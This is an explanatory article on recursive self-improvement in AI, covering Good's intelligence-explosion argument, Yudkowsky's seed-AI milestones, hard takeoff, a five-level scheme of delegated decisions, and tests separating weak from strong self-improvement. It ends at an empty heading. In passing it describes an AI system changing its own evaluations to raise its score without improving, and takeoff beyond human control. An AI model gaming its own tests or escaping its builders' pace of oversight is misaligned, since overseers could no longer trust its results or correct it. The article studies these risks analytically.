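# From Working Prototype to Recursive Self-Improvement: How Self-Improving AI Is Built in Stages and Why the Transition Is Hard to See

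## Seed AI and recursive self-improvement: the basic ideas

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which each improvement to an AI system makes the system better at producing the next one. A seed AI is a system designed to start this process. It can understand and change its own design, and in time it would no longer need its builders. Both ideas are decades older than the systems that now give them practical interest, and AI companies today use the language of RSI to describe work in their own laboratories.

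Self-modification is any change a system makes to its own code, weights or training, whether or not the change makes it better. Programs that modify themselves are not new. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code to evade detection software, but their underlying algorithm stays the same, as Yampolskiy (2015) points out in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*.

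A system can make useful changes to itself without improving recursively. For example, a program that speeds up other programs can be run on its own code. In Yampolskiy's illustration, it might gain 20 per cent on the first pass and 3 per cent on the second, and after a few more passes nothing changes. The faster version applies the same techniques more quickly, but its improver, the part of a system that proposes, makes and selects changes, is no better. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) makes the same distinction for current research, stating that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive improvement. A system that runs and makes at least some useful changes to itself, but has not shown that the gains continue, is a prototype, and the self-optimising program would count as a very modest one.

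### Good's argument

The classic argument that the gains might continue comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; often dated to 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and that human intelligence would fall far behind. Later writers call the passage from roughly human ability to far beyond it a takeoff, and a hard takeoff is a fast one that needs little further human input.

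If Good's argument has a weak point, it is the assumption that the improvement repeats. A machine that outdoes every human designer can by definition improve on human designs, but this doesn't mean it can improve on its own design, and then do so again by as much. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, restated the argument as a sequence of generations, supposing that a first system, AI₀, can build a slightly more intelligent and capable AI₁, and so on up to AIₙ. As Yampolskiy summarises the proof, it reaches superintelligence only if we assume the "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation.

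Popular accounts often make that assumption without stating it. In Financial Express' *Anthropic warns AI on the brink of building itself*, from November 2026, an AI that becomes 10 per cent smarter also becomes, in theory, 10 per cent faster at making itself smarter. Suppose instead that each gain allows a further gain only half as large: 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5. Every generation is better than the one before, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Even an endless chain of improvements, then, does not necessarily produce an explosion.

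In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues describe the repeating step differently, arguing that machines that had made themselves smarter would spot further opportunities for improvement. The designer would get better at finding improvements, which is where the self-optimising program falls short. This version still needs an assumption about how large the gains would be, since the new opportunities might be few or hard to exploit.

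Good also predicted that someone would, more likely than not, build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, as quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. He was wrong, but his argument is conditional and doesn't depend on when the first such machine appears.

### The seed AI

Good's machine surpasses people at everything before recursive self-improvement begins. Yampolskiy notes that some critics see a catch-22 here, because the process would need superhuman ability to start, and that is the ability it was meant to produce. A seed AI would start below that level. The reference page on seed AI at LessWrong, a discussion site for AI and rationality, credits the term to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI. The term was in use by November 1999, when Yudkowsky disputed another writer's account of it in the email *Re: AI* (1999).

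The fullest early statement came three years later in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), which defined a seed AI as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky expected such a system to be weak at first. It would understand only small parts of itself and would work on them using simple, clear measures of performance that its programmers supplied. It could still be useful at that stage. An optimising compiler, which turns human-written code into efficient machine instructions, has no real understanding, but it is fast and doesn't get bored, and programmers long ago handed most of that work to it.

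Self-improvement becomes recursive through what Yudkowsky called self-encapsulation. Once the AI has improved one of its components, it is partly the cause of that component. Any later improvement to the AI, whether made by the AI or by the programmers, improves that cause, so the AI may be able to return to the component and improve it again. If the AI has reworked only a few small parts, these second-round effects are small and the programmers still do nearly all the important work. The effects grow as the AI becomes responsible for more of itself. The final stage, after a series of milestones that Yudkowsky also set out, is open-ended self-improvement. By the time the AI has used up every improvement it can see, it has become capable enough to see new ones, and progress continues without human programmers.

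A seed AI need not be very intelligent, but somebody has to build a working mind of some sort first. Self-improvement begins to yield benefits only when the seed has some general intelligence to apply to itself. Yudkowsky rejected the common misreading that recursive self-improvement is a way of getting intelligence from almost nothing. He described it as a consequence of seed AI, "not a cheap way to achieve AI". The page at LessWrong can encourage the misreading because it has the seed begin with "minimal intelligence" and evolve over many iterations to human level or beyond.

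### What there is to change in a present-day system

Yudkowsky had in mind a program made of parts that its designers had written deliberately and that the program could learn to read. In current AI systems, most of the ability lies in the base model, a trained neural network defined by its weights. These are a very large set of numbers that are set by training, not written by hand. The source code that runs the network is short by comparison and contains little of what the system can do, so a model told to rewrite that code would find no passage in it that deals with chess or chemistry.

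The rest of the system also matters, and some parts take much longer to change than others, whether a human or an AI makes the change. The times below are order-of-magnitude estimates for a large laboratory in 2026.

| Part | What it is | What a change involves | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | The ordinary program around the base model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure | Editing code or written instructions | Minutes |
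| Evaluation | The tests that decide which changes to keep | Adding tasks or altering how they score | Minutes for an edit, weeks for a good new test |
| Training code and data | The programs that set the weights, and the texts, tasks and feedback they learn from | Altering the network's architecture, the learning procedure or the mix of data | Minutes to edit, but the effect appears only after a training run |
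| Base model | The network itself | Training existing weights further, or training a new network from the beginning | Hours to weeks for further training; months and a data centre for a large new network |
| Chips | The processors on which everything else runs | Installing more, or designing better ones | Months to install, years to design and manufacture |

A system that edits its scaffold can try many versions in a day, but the base model that generates each edit doesn't change. Better tools and a better procedure may well help the system do more with the same model, including edit scaffolds more skillfully. How far that can go with fixed weights is an open question.

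Changes to training code are slow to test, because someone has to train a network with the new learning procedure to find out whether it helps. Researchers usually try the change on a small network first, where a run may take hours or days. They then assume that the result will hold at full scale, which it may not. A full cycle, in which an AI changes how its successor learns and the successor takes over the work, can therefore take months even if the AI writes the new code in an afternoon.

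Post-training, the further training of an existing network, makes each round of self-improvement much shorter. It changes the model that does the improving, and the changed model can start work on the next round within weeks. Gains in capability also come increasingly from refinements after the main training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 summary of the International AI Safety Report.

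Evaluation causes some of the worst problems, even though it looks like the least important of these parts. A system that can change its own tests can raise its score without improving, but preventing it from changing them limits it to what its builders thought to measure.

Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ on the role of hardware. Nearly any program does better with more memory or faster processors, but Yampolskiy does not count buying them as recursive improvement, because the system gets no better at improving itself. It would have to engineer a faster type of memory. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, sets a stricter standard in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (October 2026). He holds that a system cannot recursively self-improve unless it can also enhance its own training and hardware, and test the result exhaustively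 in real-world settings. This seems too strict as a definition, because a better learning procedure can produce a better successor on the same chips, and that successor may find a better procedure again. Bentley's requirement is more convincing as a warning that hardware could limit how far such a loop runs, since every experiment uses chips and better software does not make a data centre larger.

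### From one program to a laboratory

The original idea of recursive self-improvement was a single program that rewrote its own source code, with programmers who stepped aside at some point. People now use the term for a process that involves a whole laboratory. Its researchers write code, choose the network's architecture, tune the training settings and manage the clusters of chips, and the laboratory's existing models do a growing share of this work in building the next model. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, says that people drove every step of AI development for most of its history and that Anthropic now delegates more and more of it to AI.

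The companies' descriptions have changed along with the work. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called researchers' use of AI to develop better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", according to Fortune (2025). He added that this was not the same as an AI updating its own code with complete autonomy. That October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote of "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy", as quoted in Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* By May 2026 Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, thought that people might soon be able to build a system smart enough to develop its own successor, which he said would mark the start of recursive self-improvement.

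It is less clear what the "self" in self-improvement is when a laboratory is involved, a question Salvaggio (2026) raises in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. A model that writes training code for its successor usually keeps the same weights while it works, and the successor has different ones. The organisation provides the continuity through its staff, chips, and accumulated code and data. Yampolskiy raised a similar problem in 2015. He observed that a truly recursive system might replace most of its own code from one generation to the next, and tentatively suggested reading RSI as "recursive source-code improvement" to avoid the problem. He called the mixed arrangement of scientists and AI indirect recursive improvement, as opposed to direct improvement, in which the system makes all the changes itself. He doubted that the mixed arrangement of his day counted as self-improvement,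 because the scientists themselves were not getting any better. That objection weakens as models do more of the work, since the models do get better.

"Recursive self-improvement" now covers both arrangements. *What is recursive self-improvement?*, an Associated Press report published by Fortune in September 2026, found that leading AI companies define the term differently. Some use it for any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, and others for an AI doing that work fully autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the reporters that the first kind had been going on for years, because people use each generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Anthropic wrote of the second kind in June 2026 that "we are not there yet".

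Dean Ball, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, proposed the terms weak and strong recursion in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (November 2026). Weak recursion occurs when a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron tools to make iron or railways carried the materials for more railway. Strong recursion occurs when a technology can plan and build its successor on its own, which as far as anyone knows has never happened. These terms are easy to confuse with Yudkowsky's older pair, weak and strong self-improvement, but Ball's depend on who is in charge, while Yudkowsky's depend on whether the improver itself gets better.

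Autonomy and acceleration can each occur without the other. People in a laboratory could make every important decision and still find that each model makes the next one markedly easier to build. A fully autonomous system could produce a series of successors, each a smaller advance than the one before, like the 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent above. Autonomy is also a matter of degree. When the most capable coding systems were much weaker than those of late 2026, Scientific American listed the jobs that still fell to people as setting goals, designing experiments and deciding which changes count as progress. An AI might take over the experiments years before anyone trusts it to set the goals. In November 2026, Ball still suspected that human researchers very often specified the tasks.

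The choice of meaning matters for regulation. A rule against "recursive self-improvement" in the strong sense would prohibit something that, by the companies' own accounts, has not yet happened, while a rule against it in the weak sense would apply to a researcher who asks a model to fix a bug in the training code. Ball wants laws that keep people in control of how AI companies develop their systems, but he opposes a ban on using AI to help build better AI.

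## The stages in which a self-improving AI is expected to be built

Plans for a self-improving AI differ in what they count as progress. Yudkowsky's 2001 plan lists what programmers would have to get working, starting with the simplest possible thought. A widely reported scheme from September 2026 starts from trained models that already write code, and its levels depend on how many decisions about their improvement people let the models make.

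### The milestones of 2001

In *Milestones for GISAI*, an email of 5 August 2001, Yudkowsky gave the order in which he expected to build a seed AI. GISAI stands for "General Intelligence and Seed AI", his design document at the time. At the first milestone, the parts of the system work in isolation. At the second, they work together to create "a single choreographed thought".

A choreographed thought is one that the programmers pick in advance. They decide which symbols it will contain and how they fit together, then run the system and fix whatever breaks until it produces the thought. Yudkowsky ruled out special-case code written only to make the demonstration work. The machinery had to be general, even though it had so far worked in only one instance.

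His example was a symbol for "three billiard balls". At first the programmers write it by hand. The symbol might work by retrieving a prototype from memory, such as a stored group of three, and matching its members one to one with the balls in view. The symbol applies if nothing is left over on either side. The programmers can then delete the symbol and walk the system through forming it again, which is still choreography. Finally, they test whether the AI can form the symbol without guidance by deleting it again and putting the AI in a simple model world where the idea of three billiard balls is both obvious and useful.

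After the second milestone the plan divides into three tracks.

| Track | First step | Steps in between | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | Programmers write "three billiard balls" by hand | The system handles "three sets of four billiard balls" and can count; programmers write "number" by hand; the system re-forms deleted symbols, with help and then without | The system forms "number" by itself |
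| Thoughts | The system has several fixed structures with blanks that accept different symbols | It has enough structures to express simple plans and descriptions, at the level of a child's first reading book | Symbols combine as freely as words in grammatical sentences |
| Deliberation | In one arranged case, the system selects a structure, fills in the blanks and has the thought, which changes what it is imagining | It goes through an arranged sequence of thoughts | It produces real sequences of thoughts that nobody arranged |

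The tracks can advance separately because each needs only the first steps of the other two. Yudkowsky expected the programmers to finish them in roughly the reverse of his listed order, with deliberation first, then thoughts, then symbols. He thought forming "number" without help would be extremely difficult.

He expected modest capabilities from these steps. His optimistic guess was that an AI could learn tic-tac-toe once it had real sequences of thoughts, a few structures with blanks, and symbols on the level of "three sets of four billiard balls". His less optimistic guess was that it would also need to form a simple symbol unaided. He expected "serious intelligence and occasional creativity" only after the thought track was also complete and "number" was in place, even if only hand-written. He added that he had left out much, including memory, the senses and several things that had to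 happen before the first milestone.

The three tracks reappear in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, the longer work of 2002, as the top three of five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. There Yudkowsky explained why he wanted all the parts running together while each was still crude. Evolution produced very complex animals before it added general intelligence. An AI project could instead start with a complete but "imbecilic mind" and use whatever intelligence it had to help build the rest. Until the whole system works, its builders can use only the unintelligent abilities of the separate parts.

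### Three stages, and the safety work due before each point

The same email groups all this work into three stages. In stage I, the programmers try to reach general intelligence, and any self-modification is unintelligent. Yudkowsky assumed that a process like the one in Eurisko would be "grinding away in the background" throughout this stage. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, used its rules of thumb to improve those same rules. Such a process can find better rules without understanding the system they belong to.

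In stage II the AI applies its general intelligence to itself. It comes to understand its own design and rewrites itself in machine code, the instructions that a processor executes directly. *Levels of Organization* gives an example of how such understanding might begin. An AI notices that it has a certain kind of thought when it gives more computing power to one of its subprocesses, and that these thoughts are useful in certain situations. The next time it meets such a situation, it deliberately gives the subprocess more power. Yudkowsky also proposed that an AI could have a sense for code, as people have sight for objects. He thought this sense might let a fairly primitive general intelligence program better than people, who have to work out what code does by abstract reasoning.

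Stage III raises the AI's skills to human level, especially its skill in design, or gives it more hardware, or both. By then the humans teach more than they program. They teach the AI whatever it asks about, and they deliberately work on its understanding of design, cognition and what Yudkowsky called, "for lack of a better word", philosophy. He expected stage III to pass more quickly than the others, even if it took more human input in total, because advising a capable system accomplishes more than writing code.

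A hard takeoff could begin in any of these stages. Yudkowsky defined it as a climb in self-improvement that needs no significant further human input and does not stop until the AI has far surpassed human intelligence. A takeoff might start when the AI first modifies its own code or when it completes stage II, but he insisted that the term refers to neither event. Self-improvement could stall after either one. An AI that edits one of its rules in stage I may find nothing else to improve. An AI at the end of stage II can redesign itself, but it may be a less skilled designer than its teachers and unable to progress without them.

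His best guess was that a hard takeoff would begin after the AI had a humanlike kind of intelligence but well before it matched people. For safety planning, he assumed more pessimistically that it could conceivably begin in stage II or even stage I, because he could not tell which of his planned components a hard takeoff required.

This affected the order of the safety work. Yudkowsky's name for an AI with reliably benevolent goals was Friendly AI, and he distinguished its structure from its content. An AI is structurally complete in this respect when it has all the machinery it needs to reason about its goals and correct them, even if the goals themselves are still sketchy. He set two deadlines:

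- Before the AI rewrites itself in machine code, or shows significant creativity in modelling itself, it must be structurally complete with respect to Friendliness. Ideally this happens much sooner, before the structure of its general intelligence is complete.
- Before a hard takeoff starts, the Friendly AI work should be finished. If it isn't, the AI must at least have the goal of a controlled ascent, in which it holds back its own improvement so that its programmers can keep up, along with an ordinary program feature to the same effect where that applies. It should also be structurally complete in its deliberation about Friendliness "if at all possible".

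Under the pessimistic assumption, the second deadline could arrive first, even though it looks like the later and stricter of the two. If a takeoff began in stage I, the AI would not yet have rewritten itself in machine code, and the programmers might not have had time to complete the structure. That would explain why the fallback is less demanding. But Yudkowsky thought that both the structure and a real controlled-ascent goal were possible in stage I, so a careful project would not need to rely on the exception. In effect, he wanted most of the safety architecture in place while the AI was still too weak to do anything impressive.

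### Ordering changes by how deep they go

These stages follow the construction of one system over time. Self-improvement can also be ordered by the part of the system it changes. The lowest level is hardware, which a system might add to or replace. The second is learning, in which the system gains knowledge without much change to its structure. The third is code, where changes range from a small new subprogram to a new central algorithm. The highest is goals, including the intermediate goals that a system adopts as means to an end. A system can also gain by acquiring resources such as money or allies, or by running more copies of itself that divide the work, though both kinds of gain fall partly outside the system.

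The gains at each level probably shrink as the easy ones run out, but gains at different levels can multiply. Suppose a system doubles its output with better hardware, doubles it again by learning, and doubles it a third time with better code. It now produces eight times as much, but this isn't recursion, because none of the doublings made the system better at finding the next one. An observer who saw only the eightfold increase could easily mistake it for the start of an intelligence explosion.

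Deeper changes are also riskier. A system can usually learn something or add a subprogram while it keeps running, and can undo the change if it was a mistake. Replacing the central algorithm means stopping the system and starting a different one, which may not work. A mistake in the final goal is worse, because the changed system would evaluate the mistake by its new goal and find no error. A developer in no hurry would therefore make many small, shallow changes and few deep ones, but competition might push a developer to make more deep changes.

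### Five levels of delegated decisions

The five-level scheme comes from *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a preprint by Duan and colleagues, a group of 35 Chinese researchers, some of whom work at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They posted it on 10 September 2026 and revised it five days later. It had not been peer reviewed when Live Science covered it at the end of October. The middle column below follows The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). The right-hand column applies each level to an invented example, a coding model that is bad at working with databases.

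| Level | What the AI takes over | The coding model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carrying out upgrades that people designed | Engineers notice the weakness and write a training procedure, and the model runs it |
| 2 | Diagnosing its weak spots and deciding how to fix them | The model goes through its own failures, identifies databases as the problem and chooses a remedy |
| 3 | Deciding what to learn next | The model concludes that it needs practice with large, badly documented databases and creates the exercises |
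| 4 | Deciding how to adapt after deployment | Customers switch to a new kind of database, and the model notices and adjusts |
| 5 | Redesigning the improvement process itself | The model finds that its exercises are a poor guide to real work and changes how it creates them, and its successor starts with the new method |

According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, an improvement counts only if it persists beyond a single task and passes to successor systems, so a chatbot that corrects one of its answers has not improved itself. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) similarly separates local improvement, which disappears when the episode ends, from changes that a system carries into later interactions. Its third category, recursive development, is close to Level 5 and covers changes to the procedures that generate, evaluate or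 admit future updates.

From Level 2 the AI chooses its immediate targets, such as which weakness to work on, and from Level 3 it chooses what to study. But according to The Rundown AI, even at Level 5 the scheme allows people to set the objectives, protect the evaluations, grant access to resources and veto releases. An AI can therefore reach Level 5 without being independent of its builders.

Duan and colleagues sorted 491 papers into these levels. They put 75.4 per cent at Levels 1 and 2, just under a fifth at Levels 3 and 4, and 5.9 per cent, or about 29 papers, at Level 5. These proportions depend on what researchers find interesting enough to publish, so they don't show how much of the work inside a large company takes place at each level. A place at Level 5 also doesn't mean that a system keeps getting better, since sustained gains over successive generations of models remain an open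 problem.

They expect progress through the levels to be easiest in software, where a program can test a change and get a result almost immediately. Feedback in robotics, science and medicine is slower and costs more. They give no timetable for any level.

A robotics project shows how one system fits into the scheme, and that a system's level is a poor guide to how much it improves. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a coding model write programs that make a simulated two-armed robot handle objects on a cluttered table. The model drafts a program, tries it on a fixed set of table layouts, reads the record of what happened and revises the program. Once a version meets its targets, the researchers freeze it and test it on new layouts. They place this loop at the first three of the five levels (improvement execution, strategy choice and experience acquisition).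 They don't claim the fifth, because the model's weights, prompts, tools and method of diagnosis stayed the same throughout the run.

The loop produced seven frozen programs for four of the seven tasks. For five of those programs, the first draft already met the targets, so most of the successes involved no rounds of improvement. The loop seemed to help in a separate comparison, where a model that inherited the previous version and its performance record beat one that started from scratch in all eight trials. The advantage shrank to five against three when Bai and colleagues compared it with taking the best of an equal number of fresh attempts. The project qualifies for Level 3 because of the decisions its model makes, whether or not revising helps.

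*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Duan and colleagues separately distinguish structural from effective recursion. Recursion is structural if a changed improvement process produces the next change, and effective if the next change is better as a result. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) likewise treats a system's autonomy and the strength of the evidence for its improvement as different properties. This separation is sensible, but newspaper accounts of a "five-stage plan" tend to omit it.

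### What each scheme counts

The schemes can place the same system at very different stages. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes three steps. First a fixed loop improves an external product, then an agent modifies itself, and finally a system improves the process that generates its modifications. Bai and colleagues' robot programs belong on the first step, since the model that writes them never changes, but in the five-level scheme the same project is more than halfway up. Both placements are valid, because the survey ranks systems by what they can rewrite, while the five-level scheme ranks them by which decisions they make.

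Scales with numbered levels can also appear to agree when they don't. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) has a scale for robots that runs from L0 to L5. A system's level depends on what changes and on how far the gain extends beyond the task the robot practised. The scale also defines more carefully what counts as changing the improver. Suppose a robot learns with the help of a second network that scores its attempts. Training that scoring network in the usual way doesn't count, because this is part of how the existing mechanism works. The mechanism changes only if the system alters something like the objective, the update rule or the criterion for selecting changes, and keeps the alteration for later rounds. Without such a rule, almost any learning system could be placed at the top level.

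The 2001 milestones instead measure what a mind can do without its programmers' help. On the symbol track, for example, programmers write the system's first symbols by hand, and by the end the system forms symbols unaided. The three broader stages differ in how much intelligence goes into the self-modification. Of the later schemes, the survey's three steps are the closest to these stages, because they also depend on whether the system making the changes is itself changing.

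The stages in each scheme mostly don't have to come in order. Yudkowsky expected his tracks to finish in reverse order, and he thought stages I and II would overlap a lot because the AI would begin deliberate self-modification before its capacity for deliberation was complete. The five levels look more sequential, but a laboratory could build a system that rewrites its own improvement process (Level 5) and never release it, so the system would have no occasion to adapt after deployment (Level 4). *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* likewise describes three dimensions of self-improvement that need not increase together.

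Some abilities do depend on others. A system that cannot identify its weaknesses will have trouble choosing what to study, and one that cannot carry out an upgrade cannot benefit from a better way of designing upgrades. But a system needs only enough of each ability to support the next, much as each of Yudkowsky's tracks needed only the first steps of the others. A forecast that assumes Level 4 must become routine before anything at Level 5 appears would probably be wrong about the order.

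### What changed when systems were trained

The plans of 2001 and 2002 assumed that programmers would write the AI's mind themselves. In *Levels of Organization*, Yudkowsky placed neural networks among the standalone tools of traditional AI. He called them "generically intelligent" but not generally intelligent, because people could train them on any problem that offered a gradual enough path to a solution for the computing power available. He did not think they could replace a designed system of specialised parts. Today's neural networks owe most of their ability to one general training procedure, applied with vastly more computing power to vast amounts of human writing. With that much computing power, training solved far more problems than he had allowed for. One could argue in his defence that large networks develop specialised parts during training, but nobody had to design those parts,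 and the milestones are mostly a schedule for designing them.

The symbol track is where AI development has most clearly departed from the original plan. A present-day language model can say how many billiard balls there are in three sets of four, though no programmer gave it a symbol for "three" and then one for "number". It learned both concepts in the same training process, along with thousands of others. Under the original plan, developers would have worked towards each of these abilities and known when they achieved it. Instead, they discover much of what a trained model can do by testing it after training.

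Skills also arrived in a different order from the three-stage plan, in which the AI first understands its own design, then rewrites itself, and reaches human level as a designer only in stage III. Models learned to program from code that people had written, and they became useful to AI researchers without any comparable understanding of their own weights. They can help design a successor as a human engineer would, by changing the training code and seeing what happens. Models now first get their abilities through the kind of work that Yudkowsky reserved for the last stage, which is more like teaching than programming.

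Rewriting the system in machine code has lost its importance too. This would have been the point at which an AI made of hand-written parts took over its own construction. More efficient machine code makes a trained network run faster or more cheaply, which can leave more computing power for experiments, but it doesn't change the network's weights or abilities.

The plans also centred on a single program. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an arrangement in which AI agents, people and automated evaluators share the work, and different parts of such an arrangement can be at different stages. For example, the agents that write code might decide how to fix problems while people still choose every training objective. A single stage for the whole laboratory would therefore be a rough average at best.

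Some of the original reasoning has held up better. Yudkowsky expected a young AI to start by improving small parts of itself whose performance could be clearly measured, and Duan and colleagues see coding as the most promising route for much the same reason. His definition of a hard takeoff applies as well to a laboratory full of trained models as to a single program, because it depends only on human input and the course of the improvement.

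His safety deadlines are harder to transfer. They assumed that programmers would build the machinery for handling goals and could inspect it to check that it was complete. In a trained model, whatever functions as a goal system is spread through the same weights as everything else, and no one can confirm that it is complete by reading them. The deadlines also need landmarks, and the drop into machine code no longer serves as one. Level 5 would be a poor replacement because Duan and colleagues have already put about 29 papers there, so research prototypes would already have broken a rule that the safety work must be finished before any system reaches that level. The thresholds that AI companies have adopted mostly avoid this problem because they are based on how much research AI automates and how fast development goes.

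## What separates a running system from one that improves itself

Some of the robot programs got better, but the model that wrote them did not get better at improving programs. In February 2002, Yudkowsky and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was building a system called Novamente, discussed what a system with this limitation lacks.

### Weak and strong self-improvement

Goertzel described three kinds of self-modification by imagining three brains. The first is the ordinary human brain. Its low-level learning algorithms never change, but people learn higher-level methods on top of them. A student who works out how to take better notes will learn more from the next lecture, although the student's neurons still adjust to experience by the same rules. The second is an "uber-brain" that could add neurotransmitters or alter how its neurons conduct signals. The third could rebuild itself at the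 molecular level and replace its neurons and synapses with entirely different structures.

Yudkowsky replied on 27 February that the ordinary brain seemed to match what he called weak self-improvement, in which a fixed improver works on changing content. He said the other two seemed to match strong self-improvement, in which the improver itself gets better.

He quoted a passage that gives human culture and hominid evolution as examples of the weak kind. People add to their cultural knowledge, which makes further knowledge easier to develop but hasn't changed the hardware of human intelligence. In the hominid line, genetic complexity built up and apparently made further complexity easier to evolve, but evolution kept working in the same basic way. In both cases the improver was already powerful and did not become more powerful.

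Both processes were also roughly exponential, so weak self-improvement need not be slow. But Yudkowsky thought it unsafe to use them to predict how a mind that improves its own improver would develop. Such a mind might grow more slowly than exponentially at first and faster than exponentially later.

The line between weak and strong self-improvement is less sharp than the names suggest. A chemist with the periodic table, statistics and a computer discovers far more than one without them, using much the same brain. Culture is therefore weak self-improvement if the improver is only the brain, but strong if the improver includes methods and instruments, which culture has been improving for centuries. Christian Szegedy, who wrote to the same mailing list that day from the University of Bonn, raised the related objection that Goertzel's three kinds mixed conditions on the physical substrate with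 conditions on the abstract structure. Almost any reasonably complex computing system can in principle do whatever another can, so the systems differ only in efficiency. Comparing them would require specifying the tasks, choosing a measure and demonstrating a difference, and Szegedy doubted that anyone could yet do this mathematically.

A month later, in *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification*, Goertzel (2002) was less sure of the distinction. He tried to define "substructural" self-modification, in which a system changes its basic components, and gave the example of a person with a brain chip for fast arithmetic. But he couldn't say how getting the chip differed qualitatively from learning a new skill, since both let a person do things that were impossible before. They seemed to differ mainly in extent. He still held that any finite system would reach a limit if it never changed its basic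 components.

Goertzel also described a fixed improver with nearly unlimited memory and speed. This "metaprogram" searches through every program up to some enormous length, picks a simple one that would have served the system's goals well in the past, and lets it run the system until the search finds a better one. The system can become arbitrarily intelligent even though the metaprogram never changes. Strong self-improvement is therefore unnecessary in principle, but it matters in practice because no real computer could complete the search. A real improver has to find good changes in relatively few attempts, and a better improver needs fewer.

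### Five tests

If the difference is a matter of degree, a single yes-or-no question won't capture it. These five questions together give a better picture:

1. Does the change reach the improver, or only the things that the improver works on?
2. Does the gain carry over to making further changes? An agent might rewrite its own instructions and get better at repairing websites, but no better at rewriting instructions.
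3. Does the gain persist and add up? It has to outlast the task, and later gains have to build on it.
4. Can the system judge its own changes? This is harder for a general system than for a specialised one because, as Yampolskiy notes, a gain in one area may come with a loss in another.
5. Can the system go on without new human ideas, data or hardware?

Yudkowsky's distinction covers only whether a change reaches the improver. In his example of culture, knowledge made further knowledge easier to develop without changing the brain, so whether gains carry over to later improvements is a separate question.

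| Question | Compiler that compiles itself | AlphaGo Zero | Coding agent that edits its scaffold | Laboratory whose staff use AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the change reach the improver? | Its speed only | Partly: the network changes, but not the learning procedure | Partly: the scaffold changes, but not the base model | Yes: new models take over work from old ones |
| Does the gain carry over to further changes? | No, except that they take less time | Yes, within Go | Possibly | Yes, by a disputed amount |
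| Does it persist and add up? | It persists, but nothing adds to it | Yes, until play approaches its limit | It persists; whether it adds up varies | Yes |
| Can the system judge its own changes? | No | Yes, by playing games | Only with tests that people supply | Yes, but people make many of the judgements |
| Can it go on without new human ideas, data or hardware? | No | Yes, within Go | Not for long, as far as anyone has shown | No |

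The compiler improves itself only once. Suppose programmers write the source code for a new optimising compiler and translate it with an old, crude one. The result, compiler A, has all the new techniques but runs slowly because the crude compiler produced it. The programmers then use A to translate the same source code and get compiler B, which has the same techniques and runs fast. If they translate the source code again with B, they get another copy of B, because A and B follow the same rules and so turn the same input into the same output. Yampolskiy's self-optimising program takes a few more passes to stop improving, presumably because each pass works on the previous pass's output and may find something the earlier pass missed.

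AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind presented in 2017, does much better. Its neural network suggests moves from a given position and estimates who will win. A search procedure uses those suggestions to look several moves ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone. DeepMind trained the network to imitate the search's choices and to predict the winner. The improved network made the search stronger, which gave the network better choices to imitate. A new version of the network replaced the current best only if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 games against it.

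AlphaGo Zero started with no human games to learn from, and within three days it was playing Go far above human level. Yudkowsky noted this in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), but saw nothing in the program that he would "remotely consider as seed AI". It cannot examine its own search procedure and look for a better one, and its skill at Go does not help it design Go programs. It can judge its changes and keep improving without help because Go makes both unusually easy. The rules determine who has won, and the program always has an opponent of its own strength. A system can therefore become superhuman at something within days while its learning procedure stays fixed, so a steep rise in ability is weak evidence of strong self-improvement.

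Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the coding agent can read and rewrite part of its own improver, but it has no equivalent of the rules of Go for judging whether a rewrite helped. Carry-over is plausible because editing a scaffold is a programming task, so an agent that becomes better at programming may also become better at editing itself. Several groups have tested whether this happens.

There is evidence of carry-over in the laboratory, but it is hard to interpret. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems in May, and that engineers merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Models are clearly doing work that goes into later models. But progress does not necessarily rise as much as code output, and Anthropic notes that such figures probably overstate the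 gain. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported in May that design cycles were getting shorter, with people still in the loop. We would expect shorter cycles if each model helped to build the next, but a laboratory could also shorten them by hiring more staff or buying more chips.

### Chiang's compiler argument

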